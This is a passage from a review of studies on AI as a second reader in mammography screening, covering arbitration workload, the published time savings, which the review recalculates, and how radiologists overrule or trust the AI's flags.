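*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reported the largest increase in arbitration among these studies, from 3.3% to 12.3%. It simulated AI as the second reader for 275,900 cases from seven sites in the UK and Hungary. The AI's operating point explains most of the increase. At the three British centres, the AI flagged 10% to 11% of women without cancer, while the first readers flagged 3% to 5%. The original second readers were also unblinded, which probably kept the starting rate low.

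Even so, Sharma and colleagues estimated that total workload would fall by 44.8% if an arbitration took as long as one reading, and by 30.0% if it took as long as four. The AI saves one reading per woman, so in any of these studies the break-even length of an arbitration, measured in readings, is one divided by the rise in the arbitration rate. The rise in Sharma and colleagues' study was nine percentage points, so the saving would disappear if an arbitration took as long as about 11 readings (1 ÷ 0.09).

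The effect also depends on which reader the AI replaces. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, tested a different AI on 249,402 examinations from the same Danish region. Replacing the first reader raised the arbitration rate by 0.99 percentage points and left sensitivity about the same. Replacing the second reader raised it by 1.22 points and lowered sensitivity by 1.58 points, a loss of about 30 cancers. Second readers in this region were usually senior radiologists and were more accurate than first readers. A service that introduces AI therefore has to consider who will do the remaining human reading.

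| Simulation | Extra arbitrations per 1,000 women | Break-even cost of one arbitration, in readings |
|---|---|---|
| Elhakim and colleagues (2024), AI replaces first reader | 10 | 101 |
| Elhakim and colleagues (2023), specificity matched | 11 | 91 |
| Elhakim and colleagues (2024), AI replaces second reader | 12 | 82 |
| Larsen and colleagues, AI flags 5.8% | 16 | 64 |
| Elhakim and colleagues (2023), sensitivity matched | 23 | 44 |
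| Kelly and colleagues | 40 | 25 |
| Larsen and colleagues, AI flags 10.1% | 54 | 19 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 90 | 11 |

In all eight rows, the AI would save time if an arbitration took as long as five readings. But the number of extra arbitrations varies ninefold, and a service cannot predict its own number from the type of design alone. Apart from Kelly and colleagues' study, these simulations date from 2022 to 2024 and used the AI versions of that time, so they are a poor guide to how often a current product would disagree with a reader.

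These simulations may also be too optimistic. The Danish researchers chose the AI's operating points using the same mammograms they then tested it on, and the Norwegian team set its 5.8% in a similar way. A live service doesn't have this advantage, as Kelly and colleagues' London test showed.

AI triage, by contrast, reduced arbitration. In one of Larsen and colleagues' scenarios, one person read the half of the examinations with the lowest AI scores and two people read the rest. Consensus cases fell from 8.8% to 7.9%. The programme would have found 747 of its 752 screen-detected cancers, but ordinary readings would have fallen by only 25%.

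The 2024 Danish study also simulated a system in which the AI alone passed the lowest-scoring examinations as normal and recalled the women with the highest-scoring ones, while two people read the remaining half. Arbitration fell by 0.88 percentage points and sensitivity rose by 1.33 points. Elhakim and colleagues considered this the most accurate of their three designs, but national guidelines did not allow a programme to leave out both human readers.

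### Guessing what the arbitrator would decide

A simulation can reuse the original arbitrator's decision when the two human readers disagreed, but no such decision exists when they agreed and the AI would have contradicted them. Researchers have filled in these missing decisions in very different ways, and their choice of method strongly affects the numbers of cancers and recalls they report.

Sharma and colleagues used the original second reader's opinion as the arbitrator's decision whenever there was no arbitration on record, which meant that the two readers had agreed. The simulated arbitrator therefore overruled the AI whenever it flagged a mammogram that both readers had judged normal. As a result, the simulated double reading found only 27 of the 111 interval cancers that the AI had flagged, and 37 of the 177 next-round cancers.

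Sharma and colleagues reasonably describe their detection results as a likely lower limit. They also suggest that a sensitive AI could help reduce recalls. In their simulation, the overall recall rate stayed at 3.8% in the UK and fell from 9.2% to 7.8% in Hungary. These recall figures deserve less weight than the detection results, because the simulated arbitrator automatically dismissed the AI's new flags, so those flags could not lead to any healthy women being recalled.

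Larsen and colleagues counted a woman as recalled only if the programme had actually recalled her. This also made a lower recall rate likely, and the rate fell from 3.2% to 2.7%. With the AI flagging 5.8% of examinations, detection would have been 5.9 per 1,000 examinations if the meeting had recognised none of the interval cancers that the reader or the AI sent to it, and 6.5 if it had recognised all of them. The actual rate with two readers was 6.1, so the simulation does not show whether more or fewer cancers would have been detected with the AI.

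In both Danish studies, Elhakim and colleagues simulated an arbitrator with the same sensitivity and specificity as the real ones. This is more realistic because the arbitrator could accept or reject the AI's opinion. In the 2023 study, with the AI's specificity matched to the first readers', the programme would have found 79 more interval cancers but missed 66 of the cancers it had originally detected at screening.

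The weakness is that the real arbitrators achieved their accuracy on cases that had worried at least one radiologist. Cancers that only an AI flags may be harder to recognise. Larsen and colleagues cite a Swedish review of 429 interval cancers. An AI had given its highest score to the mammograms of 143 of them. The reviewers judged that 83 of these mammograms showed at least a minimal sign of cancer in the place the AI had marked. An arbitrator would have had little reason to trust the mark in the other 60. The reviewers also knew that every woman had developed cancer, which an arbitrator would not know.

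A more recent Dutch study had no arbitrator to filter the AI's recalls. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes this 2025 analysis of 42,236 mammograms, led by the radiologist Ritse Mann. Ordinary double reading had recalled 1,244 women (2.9%). One reader plus the AI recalled 2,112 (5.0%), which seems to include every woman whom either would have recalled. Sensitivity rose by 8.4%. The combination found 282 of the 291 cancers detected at the original screen, along with 29 interval cancers and 38 that doctors diagnosed later. Mann's team called for an effective arbitration process to deal with the recalls. Their result is close to an upper limit on both the benefit and the number of recalls, while Sharma and colleagues' result is close to a lower limit.

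Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell tested how much the assumption matters, using 108,970 consecutive screens from Western Australia. In 20,120 of these (18%), a radiologist and an AI disagreed and nobody had arbitrated. That share is higher than the total arbitration rate in any of the European simulations. If each arbitration took as long as five ordinary readings, these cases would take as much time as about 100,000 readings, while the AI would save about 109,000. The service would also avoid some of its old arbitrations, but the net saving would still be much smaller than 32%.

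The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which chance determined whether the arbitrator recalled each of these women. They varied the probability of recall separately for women with a screen-detected cancer, women with an interval cancer and women without cancer. The programme actually found 6.97 cancers per 1,000 screens. A perfect arbitrator would have raised this to 7.30, an increase of about 5%.

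Even a small improvement in detection required good arbitration. If the arbitrator recognised all the screen-detected cancers among the disagreements, they also had to recognise at least 63% of the interval cancers for the programme to be more than 95% likely to beat its actual detection rate. If they recognised only 80% of the screen-detected cancers, they had to recognise at least 91% of the interval cancers. Marinovich and colleagues conclude that better detection depends on arbitrators accepting the AI's opinion in most of the interval cancers.

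Arbitrators would also have to reject nearly all of the false alarms. The overall recall rate exceeded the programme's 3.38% once the arbitrator recalled more than 6.5% of the women without cancer, or about one in fifteen. The third readers in Garnett's audit sent 27% of disputed cases for assessment, and most of those women did not have cancer. Those cases had worried a human reader, so arbitrators might well dismiss more of an AI's flags. But they would have to recall a much smaller share of women without cancer than those third readers did, while still catching most of the interval cancers, which are among the hardest to see.

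The maximum gain of 5% in Australia is far below the 18% to 20% that Kelly and colleagues report, partly because Kelly and colleagues included next-round cancers, which gave the AI many more chances to find cancers that the readers had missed. Marinovich and colleagues counted only screen-detected and interval cancers.

These differences also make it hard to combine the studies. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière pooled 13 studies, including Sharma and colleagues' and the 2023 Danish one. Where AI acted as an independent reader, cancer detection was about the same as with double reading. Recalls were 12% higher, with an uncertainty range from 10% lower to 39% higher. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the variation to the studies' arbitration rules and operating points. Some of the simulated arbitrators could not accept the AI's new flags, so the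 average is not a good prediction for a real service.

According to the review, replacing a second reader may also simply shift effort to arbitration. Reading times in Kelly and colleagues' model partly support this. If each arbitration takes as long as five readings, the extra arbitration uses up about a fifth of the time saved on ordinary reading. The saving is still considerable, but more of the remaining work falls to the people who arbitrate.

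More simulations of this kind cannot show how arbitrators would treat the new cases. Warren and colleagues had 22 NHS readers arbitrate them.

### Asking a second person before the arbitrator

One design avoids most of the extra arbitration by counting the AI as the second reader only when it agrees with the first. If it disagrees, a second person reads the mammogram, and the case goes to arbitration only if the two people disagree. *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) describes a simulation of this design on 280,594 cases from seven sites in two countries.

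The AI agreed with the first reader in 245,395 cases (87%), and these needed no second person. The other 35,199 (13%) would all have gone to arbitration if the AI had been an ordinary second reader. Under the agree-only design they went to a second human reader instead, and only 5,056, or 2% of all cases, reached an arbitrator. If an arbitration takes as much staff time as five readings, the agree-only design takes about 25% less staff time than sending every disagreement with the AI straight to arbitration. It saves time as long as an arbitration takes more than about 1.2 times as much staff time as a reading. In England it would also be easier to staff, because the second reader does not have to meet the criteria for arbitrators.

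Under this design, a woman whom the first reader and the AI both judge normal has no second human reading. Any disagreement that a second human reader would have raised never arises, and any cancer that only that reader would have noticed is missed. In the simulation, the design still performed at least as well as human double reading, within the study's margins, on every screening measure.

The simulation also needs fewer assumptions than the others, because both human readers' original decisions were on record for every case. But the AI loses much of its ability to find cancers early, because it cannot send a woman to arbitration unless one of the two human readers also wants to recall her. Most cancers that both readers originally missed would therefore be missed again. This design excludes the AI's new flags, whereas Sharma and colleagues' simulation sent them to an arbitrator who was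 assumed to dismiss them.

The second reader's job would also change, from reading a normal run of screening mammograms to reading only the 13% on which the AI and a colleague disagreed. Knowing that every case is in dispute might make readers more suspicious, or they might get used to dismissing the AI's false alarms. The original second readers worked under neither condition, so their recorded decisions cannot show how large the effect would be.

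## What happened when NHS readers arbitrated between a person and an AI

Warren and colleagues used real arbitrators instead of simulated ones. They started with mammograms from 50,000 women, half from each of two London centres, and most were taken in 2016. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained, of whom 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

The researchers compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. In the human arm, they kept the two readers' original recall decisions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of Google's AI. Women went to arbitration under their centre's own rule, which was discordant-only arbitration at one centre and all-recall arbitration at the other. NHS readers completed all 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm.

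The study's arbitrators also judged the human arm's cases again, although the original outcomes were on record. By definition, the screening programme had recalled all 352 women with a screen-detected cancer. In the study, the human arm recalled only 326 of them. Some of the loss may come from reading old images in a research session, and some from borderline cases that could be decided either way. If Warren and colleagues had compared the AI arm with the historical outcomes, they would have blamed the AI for losses that also occurred without it.

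### The arbitrators and what they saw

The 22 readers were nine radiologists from the discordant-only centre, and nine radiologists and four consultant radiographers from the all-recall centre. They had between 3 and 36 years' experience (13.5 on average) and read between 2,300 and 15,000 examinations a year (6,000 on average). Someone reading 2,300 a year could sit on an arbitration panel in England but would read too few examinations to lead one. Only one reader had used AI before.

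Google trained the readers, as it would train the staff of a service that adopted its system. They watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 cases from another centre, each showing the AI's decision and whether and where the woman had cancer. They then learned to use the viewing software in a pilot with 28 more cases. Google staff also co-wrote the paper.

The readers arbitrated in pairs, outside working hours, in batches of ten cases that mixed the two arms. Who sat with whom depended mainly on working patterns. For each case, the pair followed the same steps:

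1. They looked at the current images and, if the woman had any, those from the previous screening round.
2. In the human arm, they then saw paperwork with both readers' opinions. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's opinion on paper and, at the same time, a copy of the mammogram with the AI's boxes around suspicious areas.
3. After viewing the full sequence of images, they agreed on a score from 1 to 5 for each breast, where 3 or more meant recall.
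4. If they recalled the woman, they drew a box around the area that worried them. They also recorded whether earlier images had changed their decision and, in the AI arm, whether they were satisfied with the AI's assessment.

The pairs could therefore form their own view before they knew anyone else's. This protects against copying, but a pair who had seen nothing suspicious then needed a reason to change their minds, and the AI gave them only a box around the area it had flagged.

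The arbitrators always knew which opinion was the AI's, because human readers write on paper and the AI draws on the images. Warren and colleagues consider this realistic, since readers would see the same thing in a clinic. The format may have favoured the AI a little. The AI's boxes always showed where the suspicious area was, but the paperwork did not show where human readers had seen something suspicious for 25.6% of the women at the discordant-only centre and 7.5% at the other. The main results did not change when the researchers left these 954 women out.

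The researchers recorded which pair read each batch, but the paper reports no results by the arbitrators' experience, reading volume or profession. The study therefore does not help settle whether the English criteria select people who are better at handling an AI's flags.

### Similar accuracy, more arbitration

| | Two human readers | First reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
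| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Recall rate | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| PPV | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Arbitrations, discordant-only centre | 891 | 2,158 |
| Arbitrations, all-recall centre | 2,558 | 3,125 |

The difference in sensitivity is nine cancers (356 against 347), with an uncertainty range from 0.7 percentage points worse with AI to 3.2 points better. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI arm non-inferior (not unacceptably worse) if they could rule out a loss of more than five points. It met this criterion for both sensitivity and specificity.

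Five points is a generous margin for specificity. In this sample it would allow about 2,200 extra recalls of women without cancer, more than all the recalls in the human arm. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used a smaller margin. A smaller margin would not have changed the result, because specificity was slightly higher with AI.

That improvement came entirely from the discordant-only centre, where the recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7% and PPV rose from 17.0% to 20.7%. Both barely changed at the all-recall centre. The arbitration rule may explain the difference. If the AI agrees with the first reader less often than a human colleague does, more of the first reader's recalls go to arbitrators, who can dismiss them, instead of straight to the clinic. The discordant-only centre may therefore have avoided about 140 recalls because people checked more cases, rather than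 because the AI judged them better. Avoiding them took 1,267 more arbitrations, or about nine per recall.

Arbitrations rose by 142% at the discordant-only centre and by 22% at the all-recall centre. The overall increase of 53% is close to the 60% that Kelly and colleagues had calculated for five services. The AI arm had 1,834 more arbitrations and recalled nine more women with cancer, about one for every 200 extra arbitrations, and the difference of nine could be due to chance.

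The operating point, which Kelly and colleagues set to favour sensitivity at the expense of specificity, is partly responsible for this poor return. That choice makes sense if arbitrators can pick out the additional cancers among the additional flags. If they cannot, a higher operating point would spare them much of the work and cause few more cancers to be missed. Warren and colleagues also suggest raising it to reduce arbitration.

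The results may not hold for services that use other makes of X-ray machine. About 94% of the women had their mammograms on Hologic machines, which make up 52% of those in the NHS programme. Siemens machines make up 16%, but supplied only 0.9% of the images used to train the AI. Among 35 women with cancer imaged on Siemens machines, the AI arm found two fewer cancers than the human arm. These numbers are too small to show a real difference, and services with Siemens machines have little evidence to rely on.

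### The published time savings are too high

Warren and colleagues report that AI reduced reading time by 36% at the discordant-only centre and 44% at the all-recall centre, and Xi and Golden repeat these figures in Google's account of the study. The savings are smaller when calculated from the paper's own counts. The table uses the paper's assumption that one arbitration takes as long as five readings.

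| | Discordant-only centre | All-recall centre | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human arm: ordinary readings | 46,038 | 45,166 | 91,204 |
| Human arm: arbitration time, in readings | 4,455 | 12,790 | 17,245 |
| AI arm: ordinary readings | 23,019 | 22,583 | 45,602 |
| AI arm: arbitration time, in readings | 10,790 | 15,625 | 26,415 |
| Time saved, in readings | 16,684 | 19,748 | 36,432 |
| Saving as a share of the human arm's total time | 33% | 34% | 34% |
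| Published saving | 36% | 44% | 40% |

The published percentages exactly match the time saved as a share of the human arm's ordinary reading time, which leaves out the time that arm already spends on arbitration. The error is largest at the all-recall centre, where arbitration takes up 22% of the human arm's time.

Counting the double readings of the women whose mammograms the AI could not analyse lowers the combined saving to about 31%, close to Kelly and colleagues' 32%.

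Saving almost a third of reading time would still help a service that is short of staff. The published figures suggest that an all-recall centre saves considerably more than a discordant-only one, but the corrected figures show almost no difference. The centres differ more in how long arbitration could take before it cancelled out the saving. Each arbitration would have to take as long as 18 readings at the discordant-only centre and 40 at the all-recall centre.

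### How arbitration removed the earlier detection

Before arbitration, the AI arm seemed likely to find many cancers years earlier. In the next table, "flagged" means that at least one of the two readers, human or AI, recommended recalling the woman. The numbers of women are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled |
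|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (352) | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |

The AI arm flagged 124 interval and next-round cancers, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, the counts fell to 31 and 21. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

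Detection rose by about 3%. Kelly and colleagues had projected a rise of 18% to 20%, assuming no losses at arbitration. The London arm with AI recalled 12 of the 44 flagged interval cancers, or 27%, while the lowest figure in Marinovich and colleagues' simulations was 63%.

The AI flagged about 332 of the cancers that the programme had originally found, and the pairs overruled it on only 13 (4%). It also flagged about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, and the pairs overruled it on 80 (76%). They overruled 73.8% of its flags among women without cancer, so a flagged woman whose cancer was found only later was no more likely to be recalled than a flagged woman who stayed healthy.

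The clearest comparison comes from the all-recall centre, where arbitrating pairs judged every flagged woman. In the human arm, they recalled 14 of 29 women with interval or next-round cancers (48%), compared with about 30% of flagged women without cancer. In the AI arm, they recalled 15 of 63 women with such cancers (24%), compared with about 25% of those without. The AI more than doubled the number of these cancers that reached arbitration, but the pairs recalled only one more. The human arm had only 29 of these cancers, so the pairs' apparent ability to pick them out could be partly luck.

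The study counts a cancer as found if the woman would have been recalled, but nobody can know whether tests at the time would have revealed a tumour. The registration for the wider research project, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (2022), describes its arbitration part as simulated use of the AI on old data. Arbitrators whose decisions affect real women might recall more of them for fear of missing a cancer, or fewer if the assessment clinic is already full.

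### The 93 overruled cancers

In 93 cases, the AI flagged a woman who had cancer and the pair decided against recall. Thirteen of the cancers were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The study counts the AI's flag as correct even if its box was nowhere near the cancer, so Xi and Golden oversimplify when they write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" correct decisions by the AI.

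Specialists who did not take part in the arbitration had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women.

| Where the AI had drawn its boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| On the cancer, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

In the last group, 43% of the total, a pair who dismissed the AI's box was right about the area it marked. The assessment clinic might still have found the cancer if the woman had been recalled, but partly by luck. The other 48 cases are more likely to have been missed opportunities.

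The pairs also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women who did not have cancer, or about 25 for every cancer they dismissed. If they had accepted its opinion in all 2,400 cases, the PPV among these women would have been about 4%, compared with 20% for the women the AI arm recalled. Sensitivity would have risen from 49% to 62%, but the recall rate would have more than doubled, from 3.9% to 9.2%.

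The third readers in the Dutch study missed one cancer for about every seventeen recalls they would have prevented. By that standard, the London pairs did reasonably well. The comparison is rough because the Dutch figure covers cancers found at screening, while most of the 93 were found later.

Still, the women whom the pairs sent home against the AI's advice had a higher risk of cancer than average. Excluding the 13 screen-detected cancers, 3.4% of these women had an interval or next-round cancer, compared with 0.8% of all women in the study without a screen-detected cancer. Instead of immediate recall or a three-year wait, Warren and colleagues suggest that programmes could offer some groups an earlier follow-up or additional imaging, though they tested neither.

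### Why the pairs overruled the AI

Warren and colleagues offer several explanations for the overruled cancers. The evidence for these explanations is indirect because they did not test them experimentally, for example by showing some pairs a different version of the AI.

Many of the cancers may have been too hard to see. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) covered 61 Norwegian women with screen-detected cancer. At least one of two AI systems, neither of them Google's, had given these women's mammograms a score in the top 10% both two and four years before diagnosis. Two radiologists reviewed the old images, knowing that cancer had followed and where. When an AI had marked the right place, they still judged 83% to 89% of the examinations to be normal or to show only a non-specific sign that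 would probably not have led to recall.

The London pairs did not have that hindsight. If similarly few of the London cancers were recognisable, even excellent arbitrators could have caught only a small number of the interval and next-round cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

Interval cancers may be easier to see than the Norwegian results suggest. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers in women screened with tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices. They judged that eight had been clearly visible at screening and another ten had shown a subtle but significant sign. Together, these made up 39% of the cancers. Some of these signs might not have been visible on an ordinary mammogram.

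The pairs may also have dismissed some flags because they could see earlier images. An area that looks suspicious may seem harmless if it has not changed in three years. Of the 93 women, 75.3% had earlier images, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. But the AI's extra flags are concentrated among returning women anyway, as Kelly and colleagues' recall rates showed. A better comparison would be with the healthy women on whom the pairs overruled the AI, but the paper does not report what percentage of them had earlier images.

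The pairs reported that earlier images had changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cancers for which they had such images, but also in 60.0% of all such cases in the AI arm, so their reports do not settle the matter. The paper's discussion gives 71% instead of the 65.7% in its results section, and it puts the share of arbitrated cases with earlier images at 48.4% instead of 50.5%.

A second Norwegian review offers better evidence that earlier images matter. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) selected 120 mammograms from women who remained free of cancer for six years. Two AI systems had both scored these mammograms in the top 5%. With earlier images, two radiologists judged 56 of 60 mammograms negative. Without them, they judged only 35 of the other 60 negative, even though they knew that none of the women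 had cancer. Comparison with earlier images could also lead an arbitrator to dismiss a slow-growing cancer.

After the London study, 21 of the 22 readers completed a survey that asked when they considered the AI unreliable. Twelve mentioned cases with earlier images and twelve said it flagged too many calcifications; six gave both answers. Calcifications are small deposits of calcium that are usually harmless but can be a sign of cancer. The Norwegian review found a similar problem with other AI systems. Calcifications alone accounted for about 70% of the findings those systems marked in women without cancer.

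Calcifications alone also accounted for a quarter of the cancers in that review. In the other Norwegian study, 32 of the 61 women had a visible sign two years before diagnosis, and calcifications were the most common, present in 17 of them. If arbitrators get used to dismissing calcifications that an AI marks, they may miss some of the early cancers that people have the best chance of recognising.

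Extra boxes may have distracted the pairs or made the AI look unreliable. The 93 overruled cases had an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Part of this difference arises because 36 of the overruled cases had boxes only in the wrong place, which necessarily raises the average. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, so extra boxes cannot explain why the pairs overruled it.

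The AI also gives no reason for its boxes. Warren and colleagues recommend showing whether it has reacted to a mass or to calcifications, and how confident it is. Showing confidence might help arbitrators take the strongest flags seriously, but it could also make them quicker to dismiss weak ones, which may include some early cancers. The study cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Trust and experience with the AI

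By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered the survey "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five possible answers. One did not trust it at all, four trusted it moderately and one trusted it very much. The pairs were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. This comparison is weak evidence about trust in general, because a pair who have just overruled the AI are likely to be dissatisfied with it.

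Distrust may have made the pairs stricter with the AI than with a colleague, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a similar pattern in Swedish consensus meetings. But the London study cannot separate the effect of the AI label from the difficulty of the cases the AI flagged. Separating the two would have required showing some pairs the AI's boxes as if they were a colleague's opinion.

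The readers also had good reason to be cautious. Only about 12% of the women the AI flagged had cancer, and the programme had found most of those cancers at the time.

A smaller Japanese study had a different result. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography*, Nakai and colleagues (2024) tested five pairs of readers on 278 women, of whom 90 had cancer. Using AI as the second reader raised sensitivity by 7.6% and lowered specificity by 3.4%. The results may differ because almost a third of the women in the Japanese study had cancer, compared with 1.6% in London, so accepting a flag was much more likely to be the right decision. Warren and colleagues also point out that the Japanese readers used ultrasound and a different form of arbitration.

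The London study shows how readers responded to an AI that was new to almost all of them. With experience, they might trust it more or learn which of its flags to ignore. According to the Health Research Authority's public summary, *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening (AIMS)*, the researchers are still analysing the readers' feedback. Fiona Gilbert, one of the study's authors, told Imperial College London's O'Hare that the results would help decide what happens in the EDITH trial when a person considers a mammogram normal and the AI does not.

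Warren and colleagues suggest giving readers feedback on the AI's predictions and the women's eventual diagnoses. A live service could do this fairly quickly for the women it recalls, because the assessment clinic soon finds out whether they have cancer. For women whom the arbitrators send home, the answer may take up to three years. Arbitrators would therefore learn about the AI's false alarms much sooner than about the cancers it flagged and they dismissed.

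## How readers respond when the disputed opinion is an AI's

The London study could not show whether the pairs dismissed the AI's flags out of distrust or because the flags were unconvincing. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a French experiment, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two explanations by randomly varying who had read a mammogram first and whether the next reader knew who that was.

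### An experiment that sometimes hid the first reader

The mammograms came from 220 women at a breast centre in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had cancer (95 cancers in all). An AI and five radiologists with 1 to 25 years' experience marked suspicious areas as first readers. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases as second readers. For each of them, a computer assigned about half the cases to an AI first reader and half to a human one. It also decided at random whether the second reader would learn who had read first. The AI and the radiologists all used plain boxes, so the marks gave little indication of who had made them.

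Second readers could accept a box, reject it or add their own, and their decision was final. The study had no separate arbitration, but the second readers' task resembled an arbitrator's because they had to decide whether to agree with an opinion already recorded.

Second readers were better at correcting the AI's mistakes than a colleague's. Among first opinions that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the opinion was the AI's (uncertainty range 1.45 to 3.15). A reader who would be right half the time after a colleague's opinion would be right about two-thirds of the time after the AI's. Most of the difference came from false alarms.

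This could mean that second readers examined the AI's opinion more critically, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. The comparison accounts for whether the first opinion was wrong but not for how obvious the error was. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large benign calcifications, 46% of those over small ones and 21% of those over benign masses. If human first readers seldom flagged large benign calcifications, second readers had fewer easy errors to correct after a colleague than after the AI.

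Telling second readers who had read first is a cleaner test of attitude, because the cases that came with this information were chosen at random. When second readers were told, corrections rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. These percentages match 60 and 84 corrections in 440 readings each, so they seem to be shares of all readings rather than of the first readers' errors. According to the paper's abstract, the rise came from knowing that the first reader was an AI, but the results section refers to knowing the first reader's identity, AI or human, so it is unclear how much the AI label contributed. All four second readers had also studied a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and typical mistakes, which was most useful when they knew that the boxes were the AI's.

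The readers also rejected 13 correct AI findings, but no correct findings by a human first reader. They knew who had read first in seven of those 13 readings. Distrust of AI cannot explain the other six, unless the readers recognised its style of marking. Most of the 13 findings were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the number of false alarms and badly sized boxes may also have contributed to the rejections.

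### Why accuracy was lower with the AI first

| | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Sensitivity after the second reader | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity after the second reader | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy after the second reader | 80.8% | 85.0% |

The researchers set the AI's operating point to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms than they did. Based on the table's figures, the AI would wrongly flag 285 of every 1,000 breasts without cancer, and a radiologist would wrongly flag 155. After the second reader, the numbers would be 205 and 164. Second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms, but it had raised so many more to begin with that the final result was still worse.

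The 13 rejected findings account for the lower sensitivity. Second readers missed a cancer in 45 readings, about 27 when the AI read first and 18 when a radiologist did. Without the 13 rejections, the AI-first readings would have missed slightly fewer cancers than the radiologist-first readings.

### What a sample full of cancers can show

Almost 40% of the women in Strasbourg had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% at an ordinary screening session. Readers behave differently when cancers are this common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) measured this effect with 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The original readers, working in ordinary screening, had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98% on these images. When three radiologists reread them as a set, without AI, sensitivity was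 81% and specificity was 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became more willing to flag mammograms as suspicious.

The Strasbourg results show the same problem. Sossavi and colleagues reweighted their figures to a population in which 0.6% have cancer, which gave recall rates of 20.8% with the AI first and 16.8% with a radiologist first, four to five times the rate in the London study. Reweighting corrects the proportion of women with cancer, but not the behaviour of readers who have got used to finding cancer often. The readers also had no earlier mammograms, which help arbitrators to dismiss an AI's false alarms.

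The comparisons between randomised groups are more trustworthy than the absolute rates, because every reader worked under all the conditions with the same mix of cases. But the study included only four second readers and one AI, and at least one author is affiliated with the AI's maker, Hera-MI. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For example, the rate of agreement between first and second readers is 86.6% of readings in the text but 84.0% in the table of outcomes. The study supports the view that second readers do not simply follow an AI, but it cannot be used to predict how many correct flags a screening service's arbitrators will dismiss.

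Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also found that a normal result from an AI can sway radiologists more than a suspicious one. Six weeks after the first session, the same radiologists read the mammograms again with the AI's scores and marks on the screen. They changed an opinion from suspicious to normal 168 times after seeing the AI's result, and from normal to suspicious only six times. About a third of the 168 changes were wrong. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

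These radiologists had flagged far too many women in the first session, so there was more room for reassurance than in ordinary screening. An arbitrator may still face both kinds of message when the AI replaces the second reader, because in some disputes only the AI has flagged the mammogram and in others only the first reader has. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports advice from another reader study that AI companies should concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, because readers may dismiss an AI's false alarms anyway.

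### What the Stockholm meetings decided

ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, tested AI flags in live screening, where women's care depended on what readers decided. Reader studies cannot show how people act in that situation. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial's main results for 55,581 women screened between April 2021 and June 2022.

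Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram without seeing one another's opinions. Lunit supplied the AI and helped fund the trial. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it to reach a consensus, and they could see the AI's score and the areas it had outlined. If they chose recall, the woman actually came back for tests.

Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could compare several combinations. The first radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, and the two radiologists found 250. The AI alone had flagged 19 cancers, and it had marked the right place in all of them. Eight others would have been missed without the second radiologist.

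One radiologist plus the AI flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did (4,972 against 4,104), which meant about 16 extra discussions per 1,000 women, but recalls fell by 4%, from 1,629 to 1,556. Larsen and colleagues' Norwegian simulation had also found about 16 extra discussions per 1,000 women for an AI that flagged a similar share of women.

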